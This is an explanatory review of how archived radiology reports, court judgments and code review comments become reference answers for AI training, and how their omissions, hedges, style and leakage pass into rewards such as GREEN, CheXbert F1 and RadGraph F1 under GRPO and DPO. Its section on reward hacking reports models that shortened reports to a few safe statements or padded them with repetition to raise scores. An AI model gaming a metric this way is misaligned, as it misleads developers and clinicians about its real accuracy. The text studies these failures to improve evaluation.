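# Inherited flaws when archived professional records become the reference standard for AI training

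## Archived records and how they come to serve as reference answers

An archived record is a text that a professional wrote at work and an institution kept, such as a radiologist's report on an X-ray, a judge's written decision, or a programmer's comment on a colleague's code. Developers of AI models for medicine, law and software collect hundreds of thousands of these records. They train models to produce similar texts, and they grade models by how closely the output matches what the professional wrote. In both uses, the record serves as the reference answer, the standard for whether a model's output counts as right or wrong. The reference answer therefore includes any mistakes the professional made and anything peculiar to the setting in which they wrote.

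### From dictation to answer key

A chest X-ray report can be very short. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced a large collection of reports from Stanford, gives an example about a 61-year-old man. The report lists a single view of the chest, the date of an earlier film for comparison, and one finding: a small pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall).

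*MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019), the paper behind a similar collection, describes how a report like this is written at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The radiologist views the new images at a workstation, where she can put earlier ones beside them, and has a few lines on the patient's condition and the reason for the exam. She dictates the report, and voice-recognition software transcribes it. The report then goes into the hospital's electronic record, and it has served the hospital's purpose once the doctor who ordered the film has read it and acted on it, perhaps by ordering another film a few hours later.

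The reuse starts years later. The Boston researchers exported the reports, removed the administrative header and electronic signature, and replaced names, dates and other identifying details with three underscores. They also removed a segment of clinical information that the hospital's software had imported from the patient's record, so the released file gives readers less information than the radiologist had. Other software then turns each report into labels. CheXpert Plus uses 14, such as fracture or pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and each can be positive, negative, uncertain or not mentioned. These are report-derived labels, meaning that the software extracts them from the text without a new reading of the image.

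Now a developer has a model generate a report from the man's X-ray. If the model's report includes a small pneumothorax, it matches the reference. But suppose the man also has an old, healed rib fracture, which the radiologist saw but left out because it had no bearing on why he was in the hospital. A model that mentions the fracture departs from the reference, and a scoring scheme that treats unmentioned findings as absent will count a true statement as a mistake, even though nobody did anything wrong.

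### Why developers use archives anyway

The alternative, paying experts to judge every case afresh, is expensive and so tends to cover few cases. *The Cambridge Law Corpus* (Östling, Sargeant and colleagues, 2023) gathers 258,146 court cases from the United Kingdom, of which legal experts annotated the outcomes of 638. For the Stanford data, two radiologists read 1,000 samples from the images alone to make a test set, compared with 187,711 reports that practicing radiologists had already written and the hospital had already paid for. Peek and Rodrigues (2018), in *Three controversies in health data science*, suggest that perhaps the most compelling argument for reusing routine health data is that it provides very large data sets, with long follow-up, at very low cost. Reuse still involves some expense, since removing identifying details from the CheXpert Plus reports took a year and 25 to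 30 annotators.

Much of the AI work in radiology relies on two collections. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 patients, all seen in the Boston hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2016. CheXpert Plus adds the Stanford reports, which cover 64,725 patients. Both are still in everyday use. For example, *CCS* (2026), which presents a method for generating radiology reports, used 162,955 MIMIC-CXR records for training and included CheXpert Plus among its test sets.

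Published judgments also serve as reference answers in law. The Cambridge corpus contains cases from 53 courts, some dating back to the sixteenth century, though most are recent. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) used 13,253 judgments from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They split the judgments into 33,158 separate claims and trained models to predict which claims succeed.

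For software, the standard source is GitHub, a site where programmers share code and propose changes to it. Colleagues comment on a proposed change before the project accepts it. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2022) collected these exchanges from popular projects in nine programming languages. The resulting CodeReviewer data include about 118,000 training pairs of a code change and a human comment. One comment reads, "I think we should return an empty list instead of null here."

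### What the writers were trying to do

In 1991 Johan van der Lei proposed that data should be used only for the purpose for which they were collected, and he called this the 1st Law of Medical Informatics. According to Peek and Rodrigues, he worried that health data are easy to misread outside their original setting. Hardly anyone obeys the law, and people give good reasons for breaking it, but it is still a reason to ask why the data were collected.

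A radiology report serves several purposes. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* (Farmer, Bourne and colleagues, 2020) compares the guidelines of six professional bodies. The British college wants a report that will prompt appropriate care, the Canadian association says the main purpose is to inform the referring physician, and the Hong Kong college calls the report the legal record of the investigation. Records also serve financial purposes. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* describes electronic health records as optimized for billing, scheduling and clinical record keeping. *Radiology report*, a study of what referring physicians want, cites earlier work in which imaging centers preferred report structures that, among other things, made invoicing easier.

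Each of these aims affects what a report includes, though none is served by a false report, which guides care badly and protects nobody in court. A radiologist writing for a busy colleague leaves out what the colleague does not need, while one thinking about a lawsuit has a reason to mention what she cannot rule out. In *Radiology reporting*, Brady (2018), a radiologist, calls the report a formal, medicolegally important document, but also an opinion based on the information available at the time, often better treated as the start of a conversation than as the last word. *Estimating summary statistics for electronic health record laboratory data* describes health records in general as representing what clinicians observed and did, rather than the patient.

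Chambon and colleagues provide a rough measure of how far written reports differ from what radiologists see in the images. They took labels that software had extracted from the "impression", the radiologist's summary and interpretation, and compared them with radiologists' judgments using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when labels are wrong or miss something. The labels scored 0.93 against radiologists who had read the reports, but only 0.34 against radiologists who had looked only at the images. The best alternative, labels from the more detailed "findings" section, reached only 0.44 on the image-only comparison. This suggests that the software extracts what the reports say very accurately, but that the reports are a poor guide to what another radiologist sees in the image.

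The design of the image comparison makes 0.34 a poor measure of Stanford's radiologists. The comparison covered just 154 samples, rare conditions weighed as much as common ones, and the scoring counted every uncertain finding as present and every unmentioned one as absent. The image readers also worked without the written report. Still, the gap is wide enough for the paper to warn that such labels might not be reliable for training image classifiers.

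A judgment is a different sort of document because the judge writes it to justify a ruling. In a common-law country the decision is itself a source of law, so a claimant wins because the court rules that she has, whereas a lung's collapse doesn't depend on what the radiologist writes. The outcome in a judgment is therefore about as reliable as a reference answer can be, provided one can find it. Östling and colleagues note that no formal rules govern how judges write, and that readers of some cases struggle to work out what the judge decided. The account of the facts is much less reliable. Judges may select and arrange facts in light of the result, as Watson and colleagues point out, so a researcher who treats those facts as neutral input has already included some information about the ruling.

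Code reviewers write comments to coordinate a team. In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of the CodeReviewer pairs and found questions, acknowledgments and passing remarks among the requests for changes, all of which have a place in a working conversation. Asking why a change is necessary is often the most useful thing a reviewer can do, but the question is an odd reference answer for a model trained to write reviews.

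### Training on references, and two kinds of error

Developers use two main methods to train on these texts. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the reference word by word, much as a new clerk might learn the job by copying out the office's old letters, spelling mistakes included. *RadHiera* (2025), a paper on generating medical reports, gives the standard form. For an image x and a reference report with words y₁ to y_T, training adjusts the model to make the reference as probable as possible, which amounts to maximizing the sum

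log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

Every word of the reference has its own term in that sum, whether it is "pneumothorax" or part of a stock closing phrase.

A model trained this way can learn mostly form. In *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports*, Li, Renner and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the medical model MedGemma-4B on 25,245 pairs from CheXpert Plus, with written style guidance in the prompt. Its score on BLEU-4, which measures short word sequences shared with the reference, rose from 0.006 to 0.308. They attribute the increase to format and wording, and say it is not evidence of better diagnosis.

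In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, each receives a numerical reward, and training makes the high-reward outputs more likely. A common variant in this field is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same question and scores each against the group's average. The model never has to copy the archived text, but if the reward comes from comparing its outputs with that text, it still learns the text's flaws.

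The reference standard is the set of reference answers that developers treat as correct, whether or not they are true. The answer key in a school textbook works the same way. If the key has a misprint, a pupil who did the sum correctly loses the mark.

How much an error in an archived record matters depends on whether it recurs in similar cases. A random error is one that nobody could predict from the case, such as a word in a radiology report that the voice software misheard once. Errors that recur in similar cases are systematic, as when the radiologists in one department never comment on the bones.

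Large archives help with random error only. Peek and Rodrigues remind medical researchers that more data can reduce variance but not bias, and the same is true of training. Among 200,000 reports, the many sound ones outweigh each isolated mistake, but a habit recurs in the same circumstances, so a model can learn it. Such habits can be strong. In one study that Peek and Rodrigues cite, some primary care physicians updated the patient's problem list at 5% of visits and others at 60%, so the meaning of a missing diagnosis depends on who kept the list.

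### The kinds of flaw

The mildest inherited flaw is one of style. Stanford's radiologists did not use section names consistently, and a report in CheXpert Plus may have up to 11 different sections. Nearly every report has an impression, but only about a quarter have a separate findings section. A model trained on these reports learns a local format, and an equally accurate report from another hospital would score worse when judged against them.

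Hedging is harder to deal with because it alters the content. A hedge is wording that limits the writer's commitment to a claim. Brady gives the example "no fracture identified", which leaves open that the radiologist may have missed a fracture by not looking hard enough. Writers use the same wording to express real doubt, which the reader needs to know about, and to protect themselves.

Archived records also contain factual errors, such as a missed nodule or "left lung" written instead of "right lung." Some of these errors are random, but others reflect bias. Peek and Rodrigues give an example of such bias in routine data: doctors often fail to recognize cardiovascular disease in women who have exactly the same symptoms as men. A model trained on these records would likely repeat the oversight.

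Omissions like that of the healed rib are common. Only three of the six guidelines that Farmer and colleagues reviewed recommend reporting normal findings. For about 95% of the images in CheXpert Plus, the labeling software found no mention of fracture, present or absent. Someone has to decide how to interpret an omission, and the usual choice is the convenient one, that nothing was wrong. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) describes a reward that counted every unmentioned finding as absent. For one of the CodeReviewer tasks, Li and colleagues labeled code changes without comments as correct, although a reviewer may also leave no comment because she is in a hurry.

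An accurate reference can still be a problem if it depends on context the model lacks. A radiologist who writes that an effusion has grown since Tuesday has seen Tuesday's film, but the model may get only one image, often the frontal view, even when the report also draws on a side view. Some developers edit the references to compensate. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a test set of MIMIC-CXR findings with mentions of earlier studies removed. Code review has the same problem when a comment depends on code outside the few lines the model receives. Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that training on such pairs of code and comments teaches a model to guess a review instead of inferring it.

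Court decisions describe the facts with hindsight. Researchers can rarely get the papers that the parties file before a ruling, so they have to take both the model's input and the outcome it should predict from the judgment. A summary of the facts that contains the words "claimant failed to" largely reveals the result. This is leakage, which means that the input includes information that reveals the answer and that nobody would have in real use. Radiology reports have the opposite problem, because radiologists sign them before anyone knows how the patient will fare. If a later scan or an operation proves the first report wrong, it may well stay in the archive as dictated.

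## How a reference text is turned into a reward

When developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to write radiology reports, the reward usually comes from a program that compares each generated report with the one the radiologist filed. The model gets the X-ray as input, but the scoring program usually gets only the two texts.

Such a program can't recognize a true finding that the radiologist left out, like the healed rib fracture. The way the program makes the comparison determines which other flaws affect the reward.

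### Comparing words

The oldest methods count shared words. BLEU counts short sequences that appear in both texts, while ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, even if other words come in between. BERTScore instead uses a language model to estimate how close words are in meaning, so "enlarged" can partly match "big".

None of these scores uses medical knowledge. "No pneumothorax" and "small pneumothorax" share half their words, and *MRG-R1* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the pair as an example of opposite findings that training on wording can treat as almost equally good. Word overlap also rewards a model for copying the radiologist's style, including her section order, stock phrases and hedges. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) tells its raters to allow for differences in style between practices, but BLEU does not allow for them.

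Wang and colleagues tried a word-based reward, made of BLEU, ROUGE and a similar score, on a general medical model that they had not yet trained to write these reports. They measured how well its reports agreed with the radiologists' on 14 standard findings. On the Boston data, the word-based reward lowered the F1 score (here out of 100) from 19.5 to 12.7, while a reward based on the findings themselves raised it to 29.7. On IU X-Ray, a smaller public collection, the word-based reward raised the score from 6.5 to 23.0, and the findings-based reward raised it to 44.8.

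### Comparing findings

Label extraction avoids the problem of wording. CheXbert, the usual tool, assigns a report the same kind of 14 labels that CheXpert Plus uses, and the developer compares the labels from the generated and reference reports. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the F1 score between the two sets of labels as the main part of its reward.

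Wang and colleagues turn the labels into numbers: 1 for a positive finding, −1 for a negative one, and 0 for one the report doesn't mention. They leave out the "no finding" label and compute the cosine similarity between the reference report's numbers and the generated report's, which is 1 when they match. Suppose the reference reports an effusion and rules out a pneumothorax. A generated report that does the same scores 1. If it also reports a rib fracture that the reference doesn't mention, the similarity drops to 2/√6, or about 0.82, whether or not the rib is broken.

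Uncertain findings also count as 1 in this scheme, so "pneumonia cannot be excluded" has the same value as "pneumonia". Wang and colleagues argue that a radiologist who hedges is pointing to a possible abnormality that deserves attention. That's a fair reading of some hedges, but not of those a radiologist writes to protect herself.

Labels also leave out size and position, so a model that puts the effusion on the wrong side of the chest still gets the full reward. Anything outside the 14 categories has no effect on the reward.

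RadGraph, a model trained on human annotations, recovers some of this detail. It turns a report into a graph of body parts, observations and the relations between them, such as an effusion located in the left pleural space. The RadGraph F1 score measures how much the graphs from the two reports overlap. An effusion on the wrong side now lowers the score, but so does a correct finding that is missing from the reference.

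Developers often combine these measures. RadCliQ, for example, combines RadGraph F1, CheXbert similarity and text overlap, weighted so that the score tracks the number of errors radiologists count. All three measures rely on the same reference report, so combining them can offset the weaknesses of one measure but can't correct for an omission in that report.

### Judges and checklists

A language model can do the comparison more as a person would. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a fairly small model to read two reports and list the differences, using 100,000 pairs that GPT-4 had annotated. The judge counts the findings that match and the errors that could change a patient's care, and the score is

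GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors),

or zero if nothing matches.

It checks a report against the reference for six types of error: reporting a false finding, missing a finding, getting the location wrong, getting the severity wrong, making a comparison with an earlier study that the reference doesn't make, and omitting a comparison that the reference makes. *Revisiting LLM Adaptation for 3D CT Report Generation* (2026) states that a match is an observation present in both reports. If the model reports a real abnormality that the radiologist didn't write down, it therefore can't count as a match and will probably count as a false finding. The model can also lose marks when the reference mentions earlier films that the model never saw.

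GREEN's error counts agree well with those of radiologists who did the same comparison of reports. Ostmeier and colleagues also ran a test that depended less on the reference, in which two radiologists looked at X-rays and chose the better of two generated reports for each. When the radiologists agreed, GREEN gave their choice the higher score 62% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 75%). The test was small, but 62% isn't a strong result for a measure of clinical quality.

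A newer approach uses grading checklists, called rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model reads the reference answer to a medical or scientific question and writes 7 to 20 items that a good answer should satisfy. It marks each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. Another model then grades answers against the list, and the grade becomes the reward.

A checklist penalizes answers less than GREEN does for including findings the reference omits. If the reference doesn't mention a fracture, the checklist probably won't either, and an answer that mentions one loses nothing unless it falls under a pitfall. The answer also gains nothing, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to look for fractures. An error in the reference does more harm than an omission because it can become an essential item on the checklist.

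The quality of the checklist also depends on who writes it. *ConRub-Med* (2026) notes that physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a set of medical test questions, and cites evidence of a persistent gap between expert-written and model-written rubrics. Its remedy is to have several models propose items and keep those that they agree on. This should remove errors made by only one model, but if all the models start from the same flawed reference, they may well propose items that repeat its flaw.

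Graders add errors of their own. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which the judge scores an item highly although the answer lacks the required information. Simpler checklists can allow this by design. *DobicVLM* (2026) gives a chest X-ray report 30% of its reward for having the right headings, 30% for naming the structures on a fixed list, such as the lung fields, and 5% for an acceptable length. The other 35% is for ROUGE-L overlap with the radiologist's impression. A report with the right headings and an acceptable length that calls every listed structure normal can therefore earn 65% of the reward for any patient.

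### From rewards to a changed model

GRPO, the algorithm in most of this work, comes from *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. For each X-ray the model writes a group of G reports, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each report i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. As *OR Else* (2026) explains, a positive advantage means that a response scored above the group's mean, and a negative one that it scored below. Training raises the probability of the words in reports with positive advantages and lowers it for the others. The algorithm limits how far one update can go, and developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

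Suppose an X-ray shows a small pneumothorax, a pleural effusion, an enlarged heart and a lung nodule. The radiologist overlooked the nodule, so the reference lists only the other three findings. The model writes four reports, and GREEN grades them. Suppose also that the judge makes no mistakes in comparing the texts.

| Report | Findings it includes | Matches | Significant errors | Reward | Advantage |
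|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pneumothorax, effusion, enlarged heart, nodule | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| B | Pneumothorax, effusion, enlarged heart | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| C | The same three as B, in other words | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| D | Pneumothorax, enlarged heart, and a pneumonia that isn't there | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | −1.51 |

The mean reward is 0.8125 and the standard deviation is about 0.207, so report A's advantage is (0.75 − 0.8125) / 0.207, or −0.30. Training therefore makes A less likely, even though it is the only report that describes the X-ray fully and correctly, and makes the two reports that repeat the radiologist's oversight more likely. If the reward were instead an F1 score over labels extracted by CheXbert, A would receive 0.86 and its advantage would still be negative, at −0.17.

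How much training lowers the probability of A depends on the other reports. If the other three were all as bad as D, A would have an advantage of +1.73, and training would make it more likely. If the other three all matched the reference, A's advantage would be −1.73. So as the model gets better at reproducing what radiologists write, training more strongly discourages it from reporting what they missed.

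Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how small the original penalty was. If three reports in a group of four score equally and the fourth scores lower, the fourth report's advantage is −1.73 whether the gap is 0.25 or 0.01. Reducing the penalty for extra findings therefore helps less than one might expect.

If all four reports omit the nodule and match everything else, they all score 1.00 and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from that X-ray, and the reward gives it no incentive to look for the nodule. In Lu and colleagues' full training data, 35.5% of groups had no variation in score.

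On other X-rays, the radiologist will have reported the nodule. The rewards in the example then swap, so a report with all four findings gets 1.00 and one without the nodule gets 0.75. Mentioning nodules therefore earns a higher reward on average as long as radiologists report them in more than half of similar cases. This incentive persists despite occasional random oversights, but it can reverse if a department habitually leaves the finding out.

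Supervised fine-tuning on the same reference would also teach the model to omit the nodule, but it would do so by raising the probability of the radiologist's text, without the model ever generating report A. Under GRPO, the model must first find the nodule and include it in a report, and training then lowers the probability of that report.

The whole report shares one advantage, so the correct sentence about the pneumothorax in report A becomes less likely along with the sentence about the nodule. Lu and colleagues object to this uniform treatment because most words in a radiology report are stock phrases with little diagnostic content. Their system, DEER, gives more weight to the words that most affect CheXbert's predictions, but only for diseases that the reference lists as present. The radiologist's report therefore also determines which words get more weight.

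### When the model learns the metric

If a model can raise its reward without writing a better report, it tends to learn to do so during training. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen even when the reference is perfect.

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, researchers took RadVLM, which they had already fine-tuned on chest X-rays, and trained copies of it with GRPO on four different rewards. They sampled eight reports per X-ray and ran 300 rounds of training with 512 prompts each. One of the rewards was GLEU, a variant of BLEU. The scores in the table are out of 100, and length is the average number of characters.

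| Reward in training | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 209 |
| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

Training on RadGraph F1 improved RadGraph F1 slightly but made everything else worse, and the reports shrank to less than half their former length. They probably shrank because every additional statement risks a mismatch, so making a few safe statements is the surest way to get a decent score. Oddly, the other three rewards raised RadGraph F1 by more than training on it did. This may be partly because the researchers rewarded the "complete" version of the metric but reported the "partial" version.

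GLEU and BERTScore gave good results where Wang and colleagues' word-based reward worked badly, probably because the models had different starting points. RadVLM already wrote in the style of the references, so matching more of the words probably meant matching more of the findings. A model that hasn't learned the style can gain a lot of overlap from stock phrases alone.

GREEN has the opposite weakness and rewards long reports. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a model called CheXagent write four reports for each X-ray, then trained it to prefer the report with the highest GREEN score over the one with the lowest. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from such pairs without computing advantages, but the pairs still come from comparisons with the radiologist's report. With the training settings that gave the best GREEN score, the average report grew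 from 55.8 to 140.2 words, while the radiologists' reports averaged 58.4.

Most of the added text was repetition, possibly because repetition could raise the score under GREEN's formula. A report with two matches and one error scores 0.67, but if the report repeats both matches and the judge counts them again, the score rises to 0.80.

Hein and colleagues responded with a length-controlled version:

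LC-GREEN = GREEN / max(length of the report / length of the reference, 1).

LC-GREEN halves the score of a report twice as long as the reference but gives no bonus to a shorter one. When the study used LC-GREEN to choose the settings, the DPO reports averaged 68.7 words. The study did not use it to select new training pairs, because that would have taken too much computing power. The results therefore show that LC-GREEN can identify less wordy models, but not how it would work as a reward.

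The correction also makes the radiologist's brevity part of the standard. If report A in the worked example needs a quarter more words than the reference to describe the nodule, its score falls from 0.75 to 0.60, a second penalty for the same true finding.

Length was a smaller problem with BERTScore. Training CheXagent on pairs chosen by BERTScore raised its average agreement on CheXbert labels from 47.9 to as high as 54.6, while pairs chosen by GREEN raised it to at most 51.7. For a newer version of the model, GREEN did better. A specialized medical judge is therefore not always the better source of rewards, at least after a model starts to exploit it.

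Different scores can also move in opposite directions on the same reports, so reporting only one can be misleading. In *SDR* (2026), one reward raised a small model's CheXbert F1 on radiologists' impressions from 0.755 to 0.778, while RadGraph F1 fell from 0.224 to 0.160.

### Does the reward replace imitation?

Wang and colleagues present their method as learning "beyond imitation of language style", guided by clinical correctness. Lu and colleagues similarly write that reinforcement learning optimizes clinical objectives instead of imitating reference texts, and their results give this some support. When they rewarded DEER for label agreement alone, its F1 score reached 0.514, compared with 0.385 after supervised fine-tuning. Its BLEU-4 score, which measures shared phrases, fell to 0.046 from the fine-tuned model's 0.094. The model matched more of the radiologists' findings while using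 less of their wording, which helps it avoid inheriting their style.

Lu and colleagues then restored some of the style by adding a reward for word overlap. Using it from the start raised BLEU-4 to 0.081 but lowered F1 slightly, to 0.510. Adding it only in a later phase gave a BLEU-4 of 0.097 and an F1 of 0.516. The differences in F1 are tiny, but adding the reward shows that sounding like the reference was still a goal.

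The claim about correctness is harder to accept, because the clinical part of the reward in both papers measures whether software extracts the same labels from the generated report as from the radiologist's. If the radiologist missed the nodule, a model that also misses it is scored as correct. The model no longer learns to imitate her sentences, but it still learns to reproduce her findings, including her omissions and, in Wang and colleagues' scheme, her hedges.

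The test results can't settle the matter, because both papers measure clinical accuracy with CheXbert labels from the same kind of reports. A model that had learned the radiologists' blind spots would still score well. Testing with a metric other than the one used as the reward gives some protection against reward hacking. RadVLM's GREEN score improved after training on RadCliQ, which suggests that the model hadn't merely learned RadCliQ's quirks. But GREEN uses the same reference reports, so it doesn't protect against errors in them.

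Results on data from elsewhere are a little more informative, since a model gains nothing there from habits peculiar to one hospital. Lu and colleagues trained DEER on the Boston data and tested it on IU X-Ray, where it reached an F1 of 0.230, compared with 0.225 for the best earlier method. The gain is small, and radiologists in both places may overlook the same things.

Many related papers use similarly confident language. Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, train a team of models with what they call "clinically verifiable rewards". Each reward is the sum of CheXbert accuracy, RadGraph F1 and ROUGE-L, all computed against the stored reports. These metrics can verify only that two reports agree, whereas a program checking arithmetic can verify that the answer is right. Baba and colleagues also include a small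 blinded evaluation, in which clinicians found the generated reports comparable to the originals. This is better evidence than another automatic score, but we would expect the same result from a model that had inherited the originals' flaws.

Checking a report fact by fact doesn't remove the dependence on the reference either. *OraPO* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) splits each generated report into single clinical facts and tests these against labels that it treats as the truth. Early in training with ordinary GRPO, every report in about 30% of groups received zero reward, so the model learned nothing from those groups. In such cases, *OraPO* trains the model to prefer the radiologist's report to its own attempts, which means the method goes back to imitating the text where the model struggles most.

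Some rewards also use the image. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation with Evidence-aware Rewards* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to map which parts of the X-ray correspond to each disease in a report. It makes one map from the generated report and another from the radiologist's, and rewards agreement between the two. If the generated report mentions a disease that the reference leaves blank, the method treats the finding as a hallucination and penalizes strong activity on the map. It could therefore penalize a model for correctly locating the overlooked nodule.

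*Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) argues more generally that rewards based on clinical facts do not directly ensure that a model reliably represents the abnormality in the image. A model can earn the reward for "small effusion" by detecting fluid, or by learning that radiologists often mention small effusions in patients with enlarged hearts.

To find out whether reports are correct, someone has to look at the images. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), two radiologists graded generated reports for 97 imaging studies against the X-rays. They graded the original reports the same way, without assuming that these were wholly correct. Under those rules, report A would get credit for the nodule, and the radiologist's own report would lose marks for missing it. The expense makes this kind of grading hard to use as a reward, because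 a GRPO run like RadVLM's has to score more than a million reports.

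## Institutional style and local reporting conventions

Two radiologists can see the same things in an X-ray and file reports that share few words. One lists every normal structure, while the other writes "no acute cardiothoracic abnormality". Departments settle on habits like these for practical reasons, and their archives preserve them. When developers compute a reward from those archives, a model can increase its reward by adopting the same habits.

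*Reporting Practice Matters* measured how much such habits affect scores. OpenAI's o3 language model rewrote reference reports in up to 12 other styles, for example with fewer normal findings or different headings, and checked that the medical content was unchanged. Radiologists compared 480 rewritten reports with the originals and found only six pairs that differed enough to change a patient's treatment. The researchers then scored nine report-writing models against both the original and rewritten reports.

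In one case, a generated report differed from both versions of the reference on only one abnormality, a stable granuloma (a small lump left by old inflammation), which it missed. Its GREEN score was still 0.833 against the original reference because it matched the normal findings listed there. The same report scored 0 against a version that summarized the normal findings more briefly.

Under GREEN's formula, a report that misses one significant abnormality and matches n normal findings scores n / (n + 1). The score is 0.50 with one normal finding and 0.91 with ten, so a department's habit of listing normal structures can make a missed abnormality look minor.

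Style also affected which model scored better. With the original Boston references, the model Libra beat another model, CheXOne, on RadCliQ. Across the 12 kinds of rewriting, Libra lost in six cases, tied in four and won in two. Comparisons based on CheXbert labels changed less, because most differences in wording don't affect the labels.

Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, it can turn a slight preference for local wording into a strong one. In the second phase of training, Lu and colleagues add a quarter of the BLEU-2 score to the F1 reward. When all the reports in a group have the same F1 score, only overlap with the radiologist's wording determines what the model learns from that group.

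Some rewards score a report's format directly. *DobicVLM* requires a set of headings that includes one for findings. Most CheXpert Plus reports, which were written by Stanford radiologists, lack a findings section and would earn nothing for that part of the reward.

### Teaching a model Stanford's style

In their study of CheXpert Plus, Li and colleagues deliberately trained a model to follow these conventions. They argue that a complete report can still slow clinicians down and lose their trust if its vocabulary or section order is unfamiliar.

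The first step was to look for different styles among 2,000 reports. A language model trained on clinical text converted each report into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped reports with similar numbers. It produced five groups, containing 1,529, 215, 117, 107 and 32 reports.

These groups differ more in their patients than in their writing. The group of 215, for example, has many cases of pneumothorax and pleural effusion. Only the group of 107 has a clearly distinct style, with longer discussions of what the findings mean for the patient. The group of 32 has the label −1, which the clustering algorithm (HDBSCAN) normally gives to items that don't fit any cluster, so there may be only four groups, with these 32 left over.

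Next, a language model read pairs of reports and listed the stylistic features they shared. Li and colleagues removed duplicates from the list to produce a style guide, which they call a constitution. When they fine-tuned MedGemma-4B, they included the guide in the prompt, along with an instruction to use five sections. On 2,000 new X-rays, BLEU-4 rose from 0.006 to 0.308 and ROUGE-L rose from 0.171 to 0.484.

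The original model scored close to zero because its headings and phrasing didn't match Stanford's, and BLEU-4 requires runs of four identical words. The fiftyfold increase therefore shows that a fairly small model can learn Stanford's format and phrasing from about 25,000 examples.

The study didn't measure clinical accuracy or have radiologists evaluate the reports, so the model may have become worse at reading X-rays. The study also didn't compare the model with one fine-tuned on the same reports without the style guide, so ordinary fine-tuning might account for the whole increase.

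When Lu and colleagues compared DEER with 14 other systems on CheXpert Plus, DEER had the highest F1 score for findings (0.355) but the second-lowest BLEU-4 score (0.058).

### UniRG and training across many hospitals

Another approach is to train on reports from so many hospitals that no single style dominates. In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined this with a clinical reward in a method called UniRG, which they used to train a chest X-ray model, UniRG-CXR. They argue that supervised fine-tuning makes models inherit the phrasing of their training hospitals, and that reinforcement learning can help models overcome this.

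Microsoft's UniRG project used training data from more than 560,000 imaging studies of 226,000 patients at over 80 institutions, according to the company's blog post. The data combine MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus, IU X-Ray and a newer collection, ReXGradient. Since the two largest older collections come from one institution each, most of the institutional variety must come from ReXGradient, which supplied 140,000 studies.

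Training started with supervised fine-tuning of an open general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Liu and colleagues then used GRPO, with 16 sampled reports per X-ray and a reward that follows the weights in RadCliQ:

0.370 × BERTScore + 0.253 × SembScore + 0.377 × RadGraph F1.

SembScore measures how similar the CheXbert labels of the two reports are. In a second step, the researchers added 0.5 × 1/(E + 1), where E is the number of errors that CheXprompt, a language-model judge, finds when it compares the report with the reference. They also penalized the model for drifting too far from the result of the first step.

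Liu and colleagues list BLEU among the metrics the reward targets, but the weights they give don't include it. Even without BLEU, wording affects the reward through BERTScore and RadGraph F1.

To test the method on unfamiliar institutions, the researchers trained a version without any IU X-Ray data, then tested it on that collection and on 11,815 private studies from other US facilities. Separately, four radiologists graded reports on X-rays from CheXpert Plus. The table shows both kinds of result, with RadCliQ inverted so that higher is better.

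| Model | 1/RadCliQ, IU X-Ray | 1/RadCliQ, private data | Radiologists' overall rating (1 to 5) | Errors per report, counted by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 2.01 | 1.11 | 3.92 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 3.77 | 2.58 |
| MedVersa | 1.48 | 0.89 | 3.56 | 3.11 |
| MedGemma | 1.48 | 0.92 | 3.41 | 3.33 |

UniRG-CXR came first on every measure. On the score's original scale, it beat the next-best model by just under 0.2 on both IU X-Ray and the private data. Inverting the score is the main reason its lead looks much larger on IU X-Ray.

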